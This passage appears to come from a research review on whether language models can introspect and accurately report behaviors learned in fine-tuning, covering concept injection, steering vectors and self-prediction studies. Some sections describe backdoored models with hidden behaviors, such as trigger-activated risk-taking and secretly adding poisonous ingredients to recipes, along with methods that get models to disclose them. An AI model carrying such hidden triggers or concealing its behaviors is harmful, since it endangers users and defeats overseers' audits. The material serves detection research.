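Morris and Plunkett argue that bypassing is unlikely to explain the "yes". A vector for text in capital letters is unrelated to the idea of receiving an injection, so it is hard to see how it could make the model report one unless the model detects the change. They give much less weight to the model naming the concept, because a vector for bread makes a model more likely to write about bread whether or not it has detected the change.

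The gambling experiments resemble the naming part. If a vector for risk makes a model describe itself as risk-seeking, the vector and the report have the same content, just as a vector for bread and the word "bread" do. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* relies on Wang and colleagues' steering-vector result to interpret self-reports as introspective. By Morris and Plunkett's standard, that result doesn't rule out bypassing.

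Even the "yes" may have another explanation. A commenter on their post imagined a playwright who has a $1,000 bet on working the word "aardvark" into a play about brain stimulation. The playwright does it by having a patient say that yes, the stimulation produced an image of an aardvark, though no one sees one. An injected vector might likewise push the model to mention the concept, and claiming to detect an injection would be an easy way to do so.

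A follow-up test gave Opus 4.1 another way to mention the concept by telling it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It still reported injections in 18 percent of 50 trials, about as often as before. The commenter accepted this as decent evidence but still thought bypassing was possible. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a tougher version with two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B. One prompt promised a reward for detecting an injection but a penalty for mentioning any concept. Both models still detected some injections and reported none when there weren't any. A tendency to mention the concept is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

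Another possibility is that some vectors resemble "yes". If so, a vector and its opposite should not both produce a "yes". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested this by adding the difference between two concept vectors and, separately, the opposite of that difference. Among pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected, both directions triggered detection 23 percent of the time.

### What the model detects

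So the models probably do detect that something has changed, but it is less clear what they detect. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. Qwen often reported an injection but named the wrong concept, and 75 percent of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". They conclude that the model detects something unusual but can't reliably identify it, then fills in a common, concrete word.

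The control questions also drew many false yes answers. With a concept injected, Qwen answered yes at many layers as often when asked whether *another* model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Even at one of the better settings, it answered yes 29 percent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. At some layers, though, it reported injections into itself more often than it agreed with any control question, so a real effect seems to remain there.

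Singh and colleagues doubt that the effect is specific to internal states. They added trials without injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought on these trials too. Even when offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart. A general sensitivity to anything odd would explain these results.

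Two other experiments are harder to explain that way. In one, from *Latent Introspection* (2026), the experimenters removed the vector before asking the question, and the model had to give the number of the right concept in a freshly shuffled list of nine. A leftover tendency to say "bread" would not produce the right digit. The answers carried between 0.52 and 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$. A content-free alarm would carry none, although the model might combine it with a lingering trace of the concept.

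In the other experiment, the model had to say where the change occurred. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) kept the text fixed and injected a concept at one of ten positions, or at none. Guessing among the positions would be right 10 percent of the time, and three small open models averaged 44 to 66 percent. Zou and colleagues then traced the answers to particular attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. "Gate" heads in the middle layers affected whether the model reported any injection. One or two "router" heads in a later layer helped select the position. When the researchers redirected the router heads to a different position, the models usually reported that position, though Gemma did so less consistently. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection,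 as long as the report depends on the internal change and isn't just a direct translation of it into words.

These results make run-time introspection plausible, since a model can carry information about its own activations into a report. They don't show that the gambling model does this. *Introspection Adapters* distinguishes trait introspection, which concerns behaviors learned in training, from state introspection, which concerns what is happening inside the model at the moment. Concept injection tests state introspection. Similar evidence for the gambling model would require finding components that carry information from the process of choosing between lotteries to the self-description.

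### Would a report from a shared variable be introspection?

Whether a report that comes from a shared variable counts as introspection depends on the definition. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a deliberately light definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. In the paper's positive example, Google's Gemini was running at a low temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, and judged from its own recent answers that its temperature was probably low. In the negative example, a model claimed to have read its poem aloud while revising it. The model had no way to read anything aloud, so the claim probably came from human writing about writing.

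The gambling model meets this definition if the variable that drives its choices also produces its report, but not if the report comes from a separately stored fact.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think the light definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can then correctly say whether they have a fever, and a causal process links their body to the answer, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, meaning that the process must give more reliable information about the internal state than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less.

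They then tested the temperature example on four models from OpenAI and Google. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. A model was also no better at judging its own temperature than another model that saw the same prompt and sentence. The models seem to have inferred the temperature from the style of the text, as any reader could.

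Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, turn the idea into two conditions: an outsider who sees only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover the fact, and the model can access it because its internal states encode it. Whether the gambling model meets the first condition depends on which texts the outsider sees. An outsider who sees only the question about the model's character would have to guess, because the question gives no hint of the answer, but one who also sees the model's answers to lottery questions would know at once.

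The gambling model probably doesn't introspect by Song and colleagues' definition, even if it has a shared variable. Asking it one lottery question takes an outsider about as much effort as asking about its character, and the answer is at least as informative when the model always gambles. A self-report would have more of an advantage for behavior that is rare or takes a lot of effort to test, such as how a model acts near the end of a week-long project.

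A model's report can also depend on an internal state without the model representing that state as its own. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* requires such a representation for introspective awareness, along with accuracy, grounding, and a causal path that doesn't run through the model's earlier outputs. In its example, an experimenter stimulates a model's "love" neurons and asks what it is thinking about. The model might begin "I am thinking about" and then write "love" only because that word has become likely. A shared variable for risk might work the same way, by making "risk-seeking" the most likely adjective when the model is asked about its predisposition.

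Singh and colleagues similarly argue that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient, because the model must also represent something about its own representations. They point out that everything a language model does depends on its internal states, including judging whether a movie review is positive, and no one calls that introspection. None of the evidence about gambling models shows that they represent anything about their own representations.

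So if one variable produces both the behavior and the report, the report is introspection in Comșa and Shanahan's sense, but probably not in the stronger senses. For someone deciding whether to rely on the report, whether it has the same cause as the behavior matters more than whether it counts as introspection.

### Models that predict their own answers

The best-known early evidence for privileged access comes from Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024). *Looking Inward* defines introspection as access to facts about oneself that cannot be derived from the training data, and uses this criterion to distinguish it from out-of-context reasoning. By this definition, the gambling model's report that it is risk-seeking is not introspection, because the lottery answers in its training data imply the same thing.

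In one experiment, models had to predict properties of their own answers. A typical question gave a prompt and asked for the second character of the answer the model would write. The experimenters trained each model on 30,000 such questions with the correct answers, then trained a different model on the same facts about the first. If training data were the only source of knowledge, the second model should have predicted the first about as well as the first predicted itself. On new tasks, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, at 49.4 percent versus 36.6 percent. Training on more examples didn't close the gap.

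They also changed GPT-4o's behavior after it had learned to predict itself, by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no new questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and the old behavior 21.7 percent of the time. A stored description of the old behavior would not have produced this shift.

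Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Given the words "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally arrive at "Fuji" and then work out that the second character is "u". This would be a clear case of run-time introspection, since the report would use the process that produces the behavior. It would also explain why the models couldn't predict properties of long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, because a model can't produce a whole story internally before writing its first word.

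The evidence since then is mixed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* recounts later work which found that models are better at predicting other models that resemble them. A model resembles itself most, which might explain its advantage at predicting itself without any special access. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports both Binder and colleagues' result and a negative one, in which models' stated judgments about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies (how they respond to prompts), but that doing well on one task doesn't reliably carry over to others.

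Self-simulation is probably of limited relevance to the gambling model. Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, whereas the gambling model was not trained to describe itself. Their questions also specified the prompt to simulate. A question about the model's attitude to risk doesn't include a lottery, so the model would have to invent one internally before it could simulate a choice.

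### What each account predicts

The most direct test is to remove something that fine-tuning added, since removing the model's general ability to describe character would ruin the report under any account. If behavior and report were learned in parallel, some removals should end the correct self-description without affecting the choices, and others should do the reverse. If a shared variable is responsible, removing it should weaken both, though perhaps very unequally, as in the toy model. Experimenters therefore need to measure the probability of choosing the gamble, not only which option is more likely. If the report is computed from the process that makes the choices, any removal that changes the choices should change the report too.

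The order in which behavior and report appear during training is weaker evidence. If the shared variable exists from the start, the model's self-description should begin to shift as soon as its choices do. But a model might first learn to gamble from surface cues and develop the shared variable later, so a delay in the self-description would count only against the simplest version of the shared-variable account. Parallel learning allows any order. Under run-time introspection, the self-description can't shift to match the trained behavior before the choices do.

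If behavior and report share a latent variable, it must sit early enough in the network for both to use it, and the same trained components should matter for both. The variable need not cover all self-knowledge. Bozoukov and colleagues found that the representations behind self-reports are specific to each domain, so a variable for risk might have no role in a report about insecure code. Parallel learning predicts that behavior and report depend on different components, perhaps in different layers. Run-time introspection requires a connection that carries information from the choosing process to the report while the model answers, like the router heads in the injection experiment.

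Belinda Li, in *Introspective Interpretability*, argues that training that changes an introspective model's behavior should also change its self-description, and vice versa. If behavior and report depend on a shared variable, both effects should occur. In the toy model, training the report alone until it rises by 2.0 would raise the tendency to gamble by 1.2. Under run-time introspection, the model's choices influence its report, so training the report could change how the model describes its choices without changing the choices.

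| Test | Shared latent variable | Parallel learning | Run-time introspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove something that fine-tuning added | Removing the variable weakens both outputs, perhaps unequally | Either output can lose its change while the other keeps it | Any removal that changes the choices also changes the report |
| Order during training | The report shifts once the variable forms, which may be after the choices change | Any order | The report cannot become correct before the choices change |
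| Location | The same trained components matter for both outputs | Different components matter, perhaps in different layers | A connection carries information from the choosing process to the report |
| Retrain the choices only | The report moves too, if retraining changes the variable | The report can stay as it was | The report follows the choices |
| Retrain the report only | The choices move too, if retraining changes the variable | The choices can stay as they were | The choices need not change |

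## Can one learned vector produce both the behavior and the report?

Fine-tuning seems to have added little more than one vector to the gambling model. The first evidence came from a 2025 post, *Interim research report mechanisms of awareness*, and Wang and colleagues later extended the work. The experimenters used Gemma 3 12B, a model with 48 layers, and 288 questions that each offered a safe and a risky option. In one question, the model had to choose between posting a meme that would definitely get 100 likes and one that would get either 1,000 or none. The experimenters trained one copy of the model to always take the risk and another to always play safe, and held back a fifth of the questions for testing.

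A low-rank adapter on every layer reached about 97 percent accuracy on the held-back questions. An adapter on one layer did about as well if that layer was between 18 and 28. The experimenters then asked each copy ten questions about its own attitude to risk, using plain text because in a chat format the model tends to reply that it is a language model and has no personality. They compared the model's logits (the scores it converts into probabilities) for the risky and safe answers to detect shifts too small to change the answer. Both kinds of adapter shifted the self-descriptions in the right direction, though the single-layer adapters shifted them slightly less.

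### The same push on every token

To see what an adapter on layer 22 had learned, the experimenters ran a passage about poetry through the safe copy and the original model. For each of about 90 tokens, they took the difference between the two models' outputs from that layer's MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token's vector separately. Apart from the first token's, these difference vectors had cosine similarities close to 1 with each other. The adapter was pushing the activations in almost the same direction at every token after the first, even though the passage had nothing to do with lotteries.

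The experimenters averaged 20 of the differences into one steering vector, then compared it with the vectors the model uses to score each possible next token. The most similar tokens included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. The least similar included "thrilling" and "exhilarating". The similarities were weak, at most 0.1, but are hard to explain by chance.

They also trained a vector directly, without the adapter, keeping all the model's weights frozen. This vector scored higher on the held-out questions than the layer-22 adapter did, but its cosine similarity with the averaged vector was only about 0.5, and its closest tokens included programming terms such as "JDBC".

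### Do choices and self-descriptions use the same layers?

If self-description needed its own machinery late in the network, the vector should still affect self-descriptions when added at a layer too late to affect choices. *Interim research report mechanisms of awareness* tests this with four sets of ten questions:

- questions about the model's own attitude to risk
- the same questions reworded to remove "you"
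- choices between a risky and a safe option in a new format
- choices in the format of the training data

The experimenters added the averaged vector at each of the 48 layers, in both directions and at a range of strengths. For each layer, they recorded the largest shift the vector produced below a fixed strength. The vector affected all four sets at roughly the same layers. It may also have affected the self-description questions at slightly later layers, but the same was true of the reworded questions and the choices in a new format. The post tentatively concludes that there is no separate mechanism for self-awareness.

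One commenter, Levy, thought fine-tuning might change both the model's behavior and, to a lesser degree, its awareness of that behavior, and that the vector might carry some of each change. Adding the vector would then move both kinds of answer in the same direction but move self-descriptions less, which is what the experimenters saw. Levy also doubted that removing "you" from the questions made much difference, because "Which is better, safety or risk?" still asks about a general tendency, much as "Which do you prefer?" does.

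One of the experimenters agreed that the evidence wasn't conclusive and planned to try a behavior that differs more from its self-description. But they didn't accept the argument from the size of the effect, because the four sets contain different questions, so their shifts aren't directly comparable. The post relied on comparing layers within each set, which is sounder.

The reply is right about effect sizes, but Levy's main objection stands. The layer profile shows where in the network a push can still influence an answer, but not which later components respond to it. If one component in layer 30 turned the push into a choice and another in the same layer turned it into a self-description, the two profiles would look the same.

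### Turning an adapter into a vector

Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on more tasks with the same model, using rank-64 adapters. These could add vectors in up to 64 independent directions, whereas a rank-one adapter can add them along only one, so finding a single direction is informative.

They first looked for the best layer for each task, which was layer 22 for the gambling model, layer 2 for the function $3x + 2$, and layer 15 for the hidden city of Tokyo. For each adapter, they computed the vector it added at each of 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all of the 780 pairs of vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, so each adapter's vectors lay along a single line, though they could differ in length or point in opposite directions.

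They then extracted one vector from each adapter, either by scaling 20 of the added vectors to the same length and averaging them, or by taking their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. They scaled the extracted vector to match the average strength of the adapter's added vectors and added it to the original model in place of the adapter. For the function task, the extracted vectors matched the adapter in early layers, but their results varied more and they did worse on questions that asked the model to describe or use the function. Replacing the adapter with a constant vector therefore lost some of what the adapter did.

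Directly trained vectors did better. With them, models answered the test questions in the gambling, city and function tasks at least as well as with the adapters. For the city and the function, the experimenters added the vector only at the tokens of the code name. For the gambling model, they added it only at the last token before the answer, when the model had already processed the whole question.

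This last detail shows how much the two kinds of answer can differ even if one vector causes both. When the model makes a choice, later layers have to combine the vector with information about which option is risky, because the vector can't simply favor a letter. A self-description could need little further processing, because the vector extracted from the safe adapter already points slightly toward words like "cautious" and could make them more likely. That is probably not the whole explanation, because directly trained vectors point less toward such words and still produce correct self-descriptions.

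The tokens closest to the vector for Tokyo were fragments such as "teger" and words unrelated to the city, such as "engender". This is weak evidence about what the vector does. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes vectors that made models perform a task with over 90 percent accuracy even though the closest words were incoherent. Its explanation is that such vectors work more like instructions to later layers than like answers.

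### A concept the model already has

Based on these results, Wang and colleagues propose the "fuzzy hypothesis" that training pushes activations toward a concept the model already has and uses in many tasks. This is the most concrete form of the shared-latent account, and it explains how a model can learn from single letters and answer in words.

Taken at face value, the hypothesis suggests that separate training runs should find similar vectors, that these vectors should resemble the concept's activations, and that the model should be able to report whatever it learns. The experiments don't consistently support any of these predictions.

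#### Different runs find different vectors

The learned vectors differ from those an experimenter would naturally construct. For a hidden city, the experimenter can average the model's activations on the name "London" in many contexts and subtract its activations on the code name. Adding the difference makes the model treat the code name as London, and in early layers this worked well on the test questions. But the learned vectors had very low cosine similarity with these constructed ones. In the function task, a learned vector was no closer to the constructed vector for its own function than to those for other functions. Repeating the training from different random starting points also gave vectors with low similarity to each other.

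This looks bad for the idea that training finds one existing representation, but very different vectors can have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain why. For a small push, the change in the model's output is approximately

$$\Delta o \approx \alpha J v,$$

where $v$ is the steering vector, $\alpha$ its strength, and $J$ a matrix that records how much each output score responds to each activation. If some other vector $v_0$ has no effect on the output, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then $v + v_0$ has the same effect as $v$. A model with thousands of activation dimensions may have many such directions.

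A simple calculation shows how much they can lower the similarity. Suppose that two vectors share a useful part of length $a$, and that each also has an idle part of length $b$ that is perpendicular to everything else. Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{a^2}{a^2 + b^2}.$$

A similarity of 0.5, as between the averaged and the trained vector for safe choices, would then mean that the idle parts are as long as the useful part. Wang and colleagues started each vector at random and did not use weight decay, which shrinks weights during training. Nothing would have removed parts of the starting vector that did not affect the answers, so their vectors should contain some idle parts.

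Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested the idea on two open models with vectors for traits such as politeness and formality. Adding a random perpendicular vector changed the measured trait by only about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. Vectors from two different extraction methods had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, and their effects also differed little. This second result is harder to interpret, because vectors that point in partly opposite directions may have similar effects only because both effects are weak.

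So the dissimilar vectors don't refute the hypothesis, but they take away what could have been its best support. They also raise a problem specific to self-reports, because two vectors that produce the same choices could produce different self-descriptions. $J$ differs from prompt to prompt, so a direction may have no effect on lottery questions but still affect how the model describes itself.

#### More freedom can make the description worse

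The hypothesis predicts what happens if training finds the existing concept, but not whether it will. Training apparently didn't find the concept for the all-layer adapters that failed on cities and functions, although the gambling model could still describe itself correctly with an all-layer adapter.

The single-layer results are limited evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, which usually changes many layers. Restricting the adapter to one layer or one vector may have forced the model into a solution it wouldn't otherwise have used.

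#### A behavior learned but not reported

The experimenters also trained Gemma to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger, and to play safe otherwise. Behavior that depends on a trigger is called a backdoor. A steering vector was enough to produce it, with nearly perfect accuracy on new questions of the same kind. This surprised the experimenters because they added the same vector whether or not the trigger was present.

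Their tentative explanation involves attention, where each token uses a query to collect information, mostly from earlier tokens whose keys match that query. The vector may change the last token's query so that it matches the trigger's key. If the information stored at the trigger happens to point toward risk, the model gambles only when the trigger is there to supply it. In support of this, restoring the original model's queries at the last token in every layer made the trigger ineffective.

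In *Interim research report mechanisms of awareness*, Gemma 3 12B couldn't report that it had a backdoor. Models with a backdoor reported one less often than either the unmodified model or a comparison model trained on data in which the trigger didn't predict the behavior. When the experimenters copied the original study's setup more closely, the models with a backdoor still reported it no more often than the unmodified model. The post suggests that the earlier success with GPT-4o may have been luck, or that Gemma 3 12B is too small.

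If the attention explanation is right, there may be a simpler reason. The vector has changed which earlier tokens influence the answer, rather than setting a variable for risk to a high value, and a question about backdoors doesn't contain the trigger. One learned vector can thus produce a behavior without giving the model anything it can report.

### Testing more behaviors

Bozoukov and colleagues extended the method to insecure code and to the game in which the model tries to get the user to say a secret word. They used models with 32 billion and 27 billion parameters for these tasks, and a 9-billion-parameter model for gambling. They trained rank-one adapters on a single layer, extracted a vector from each adapter, and trained other vectors directly. The scores are the proportion of answers that correctly described the trained behavior.

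| Change to the model | Gambling | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapter on all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter on one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from an adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The smallest changes scored close to the largest. The gap was widest in the word game, where the large adapter scored 0.06 to 0.12 higher than the rank-one adapter. Every method reached the maximum score in the gambling task, so those scores can't show whether the methods differ.

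The paper describes the vectors as recovering nearly all of fine-tuning's effect on behavior, but every score in the table measures reports, not how often the steered model wrote insecure code or won the word game. The directly trained vectors must have affected behavior to some extent, because their training data contained only examples of the behavior. It remains unclear whether a vector that restores 90 percent of the reports also restores 90 percent of the behavior. If a shared variable produced both, the two percentages would rise and fall together.

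Bozoukov and colleagues next tested whether reports about different behaviors depend on the same vector. They trained one copy of a model on gambling and another on insecure code, then compared the resulting vectors. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.27 to 0.19. They call these near zero, although −0.27 is much further from zero than chance would give in a space of that size. Removing everything the gambling vectors shared with the code vectors barely changed the reports about risk, which stayed at 0.92 or higher.

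Low similarity between vectors would, by itself, be weak evidence for separate mechanisms. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes steering vectors for five traits, including persistence and deference, that had cosine similarities of at most 0.086 but pushed the model toward similar behavior. A more direct test is to apply a vector for one behavior to questions about another. A gambling vector led the model to report writing insecure code in only 18 to 22 percent of answers, and a code vector led it to report a preference for risk in 10 or 11 percent.

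These results rule out a general "self-awareness" vector that makes a model report whatever it has learned. They are consistent with a separate variable for each trait, but they don't show that each trait has its own reporting mechanism, because a risk vector would still not make the model report anything about code if one common mechanism turned every trait variable into a self-description.

### Words that the model defines itself

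Most of these reports were choices among a few fixed answers, such as "risk" or "safety". A vector that slightly favors one word over another would be enough to get them right, but describing a learned vector in free text is harder.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* tests this by adding a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B and training only that word's embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input. The rest of the model stayed frozen. The training prompts used the word to request a kind of answer, as in "Give me a ~short answer" but with a meaningless new token in place of "~short". The desired responses had the property the word was meant to stand for. The seven properties included flattery, wrong answers, single-sentence answers and frequent use of the word "like".

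On average, the new words closed 92 percent of the gap between Gemma's ordinary answers and the training answers. To check Gemma's descriptions of these words, the experimenters asked it twelve questions about each one and had a stronger model, Gemini, condense the answers into an instruction. They then gave Gemma that instruction in place of the new word. These instructions closed 83 percent of the gap on average. For the word that produced wrong answers, Gemma wrote that such responses show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

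Since nothing else in the model changed, the behavior and the description must both come from that one embedding. But the 83 percent figure may overstate how well Gemma can describe the behavior. The new word appeared in the questions, so Gemma's answers often showed the behavior as well as describing it, and Gemini could have inferred the behavior from seeing it in the answers. The experimenters suspect this happened with the word for frequent use of "like".

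The model did much worse when asked for synonyms. Even the best synonym for each word closed only 39 percent of the gap on average. For the word that made it use "like" often, Gemma offered "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", none of which had much effect when the experimenters put them in the prompt. But training had started that word's embedding from the embedding of "single". For the word that produced short answers, which started from "accurate", Gemma offered "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The embedding seems to have kept traces of its starting word, and the request for synonyms seems to have brought out those traces instead of what training had added. In such a case, one vector produces both the behavior and the report, but different parts of it produce each.

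Another difference between a new word and a disposition is that the question contains the word but doesn't name the disposition. Asking what "~flattery" means is therefore more like asking which country City 50337 is in than like asking a model about its character.

### Adapters that put a behavior's vector into words

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, start from the fine-tuned model's own activations. They study versions of Qwen3-14B with seven hidden behaviors, most of which appear only under certain conditions. One model switches to French when the prompt contains a special token, and another adds poisonous ingredients to fish recipes. The models rarely mention these behaviors when asked about themselves.

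The method has two steps. First, the experimenters run the fine-tuned model on its training prompts and on ordinary prompts, and record its activations just before it begins to answer. The average difference is the behavior's vector, which they compute at eight layers. Second, they freeze the fine-tuned model and train a small adapter on top of it, using 37 general questions such as whether there is anything unusual about how it responds. The questions don't mention any particular behavior. Training does three things at once:

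- it rewards fluent answers to these questions
- it pushes the activations during the answer toward the behavior's vector
- it penalizes activations typical of performing a behavior as opposed to describing it

The experimenters then asked each model 100 questions about itself, five times each, and counted a question as a success if at least one answer described the hidden behavior. Averaged over the seven behaviors and a control model with no hidden behavior, the success rate was 66 percent. An earlier adapter, trained once on many models and applied to new ones, reached 39 percent.

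To test whether the adapter relied on the vector's direction, Kutsyk and Zieliński trained another adapter on rotated vectors. They applied one random rotation to the vectors at all eight layers, which kept their lengths and the angles between them but pointed them in directions unrelated to the behavior. The direction matters, because in the French-switching model none of 500 answers described the behavior, compared with 16.6 percent with the real vectors at the same point in training. The rotated vectors may also have made the adapter worse than having no vector at all, since an adapter trained without one still described the behavior in 4.8 percent of answers. The difference between 4.8 and 16.6 percent is therefore a better estimate of what the real vectors contribute.

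Reports also depended on how well the model had learned the behavior. The experimenters made new adapters for earlier stages of fine-tuning. The success rate was at most 8 percent at stages when the model rarely switched to French, and above 50 percent once it did so reliably. An adapter that had only memorized the training data shouldn't show this pattern.

The most informative result for the shared-latent account came from adding the same vector without training an adapter. At the best setting, the model gave a correct description for 8 percent of the questions, compared with 89 percent with the adapter at its best stage of training. Stronger steering at one layer made the model write in French 99.8 percent of the time, and in one of these French answers it denied that there was anything unusual about it. The vector was enough to cause the behavior, but the model needed additional training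 to report it reliably.

This doesn't necessarily mean that behavior and report use separate variables. Kutsyk and Zieliński think the model's habit of describing itself as a helpful assistant interferes with the report, and the adapter may only be overcoming that habit. Answering in French is also easier than reporting that one does, since a push toward French affects the language of the report. Gambling doesn't have this problem, because a model can report a taste for risk without taking a risk.

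### Enough to cause both, but is it what fine-tuning uses?

In the experiments with directly trained vectors, the experimenters froze everything else and trained the vector only on behavior, yet the gambling model's report reliably moved the right way. That could happen only if the directions that control behavior and report overlap, as they do in the toy model of the gambler. A version of the parallel-learning account with no overlap can't explain this result.

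The behavior and the report can both depend on a single learned vector and still overlap only partly. In the toy model, training raised the surface cue by 1.6 and the appetite for risk by 1.2, a change described by the single vector $(1.6, 1.2)$. Adding this vector at every token would give difference vectors that all point the same way. Doubling it would double both the tendency to gamble and the report, and both would respond at the same layer. An experimenter would get all the results that suggest one variable, even though the surface cue, which the report ignores, would account for 64 percent of the effect on behavior.

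Real steering vectors have separable parts. The method in *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) splits a vector into several others, steers a model with each one, and uses a second model to identify what each does. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) examines vectors that changed the intended behavior but also made models easier to trick into giving harmful answers, and finds that the direction responsible for this side effect can be removed separately. In *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), removing one component from a vector lowered its average success on Gemma 2 9B from 0.52 to 0.31, so that component accounted for only part of the vector's effect.

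Kutsyk and Zieliński write out the parts of their own vector:

$$v = \Delta_{\text{task}} - \Delta_{\text{neutral}} + \delta_{\text{prompt}}.$$

The first term is what fine-tuning changed on the training prompts, and the second is what it changed on ordinary prompts. The third is the difference between the two kinds of prompt in the original model. For the model with the poisoned recipes, the third term would include the training prompts being about recipes. A report could depend on this term and not on anything that fine-tuning added.

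Even if a learned vector has only one component, an ordinarily fine-tuned model might not use it. When a vector is trained with everything else frozen, any effect on behavior or report must come through that vector, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can change many layers. Wang and colleagues came closer to ordinary fine-tuning by extracting vectors from adapters, but the adapters were on a single layer.

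Steering can also work through mechanisms the model doesn't normally use. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) studies vectors much larger than the natural changes in a model's activations. In a Llama model, the vector for a task worked far better than four other vectors of the same length. In a Qwen model, three vectors not specific to the task worked at least as well as the task's own vector, so that vector's success is poor evidence that Qwen normally uses that direction for the task. Even for Llama, the paper doesn't conclude that steering recreates a natural state.

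For the gambling model, we lack evidence of what happens when someone fine-tunes it in the ordinary way and then removes the vector's direction from its activations. If the model's preference for gambling remained almost unchanged, then the vector could cause both the behavior and the report, but fine-tuning would have caused them in another way. Steering experiments that try to change the behavior and the report separately have given results that conflict with the simplest one-variable explanation.

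## Why can a model act on a learned preference before it can report it?

Steering experiments show what a vector can do when researchers add it to a model, but researchers can test whether behavior and self-report improve together by tracking both during ordinary fine-tuning. Preferences with several numerical parts suit this test better than an appetite for risk because they allow finer measurement.

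### Five random weights

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious agents. Each agent made one kind of decision. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. An agent's two options always differed on the same five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height. For each attribute, the experimenters drew a random weight between −100 and 100, and the agent chose the option with the higher total

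$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i x_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$ and $x_i$ is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled by the attribute's range. Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 60 and natural light a weight of −80, and the two condos are alike in everything else. If condo A is ahead by half the range on both attributes, its total is higher by 30 for the ceilings and lower by 40 for the light, so Macbeth takes condo B.

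The training data contained 50 choices per agent and never mentioned the weights. After training, the experimenters had the models make 50 new choices for each agent. They used logistic regression to find the five weights that best predicted these choices, and treated them as the weights the models had learned.

To collect the reports, the experimenters showed the model two options in fresh prompts and asked how heavily it was weighting each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. They told it not to state its choice. They averaged ten such reports per agent, then compared the sets of weights by their correlation, which is 1 when two sets rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

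| Weights compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Learned and target | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported and learned | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reported by the original model, and learned by the fine-tuned one | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reported and learned, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so a model couldn't guess the target weights from common sense. But fine-tuning didn't install those weights perfectly, so the models' choices may still have partly reflected common sense, and reports based on common sense would then partly match the choices. To check this, the experimenters asked the same report questions of the models before fine-tuning. The answers had almost no correlation with the learned weights, so leftover common sense explains very little of the 0.54 correlation.

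With a correlation of 0.54, the reports account for only about 29 percent of the variation in the learned weights, but they contain much more than the direction of one trait. Singh and colleagues, who are generally skeptical of claims about introspection, call this the most carefully controlled positive result in the literature.

### Teaching the models to report better

The experimenters then fine-tuned the models on accurate reports for 50 of the agents and tested them on the other 50. They repeated this with the two halves swapped. The correlation rose to about 0.75. Human subjects in similar experiments have reached about 0.80 at best.

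Each agent's weights were random and independent of the others', so this training could not have taught the models the weights of the agents in the test. The models must already have had more information about those weights than their first reports conveyed. Part of the gap between choosing and reporting therefore arose because the models had difficulty expressing what they had learned.

Plunkett and colleagues deliberately used the target weights in the training reports, even though the models' choices followed slightly different weights. The differences probably came from common sense, so training on the actual weights might have taught the models to report common sense better.

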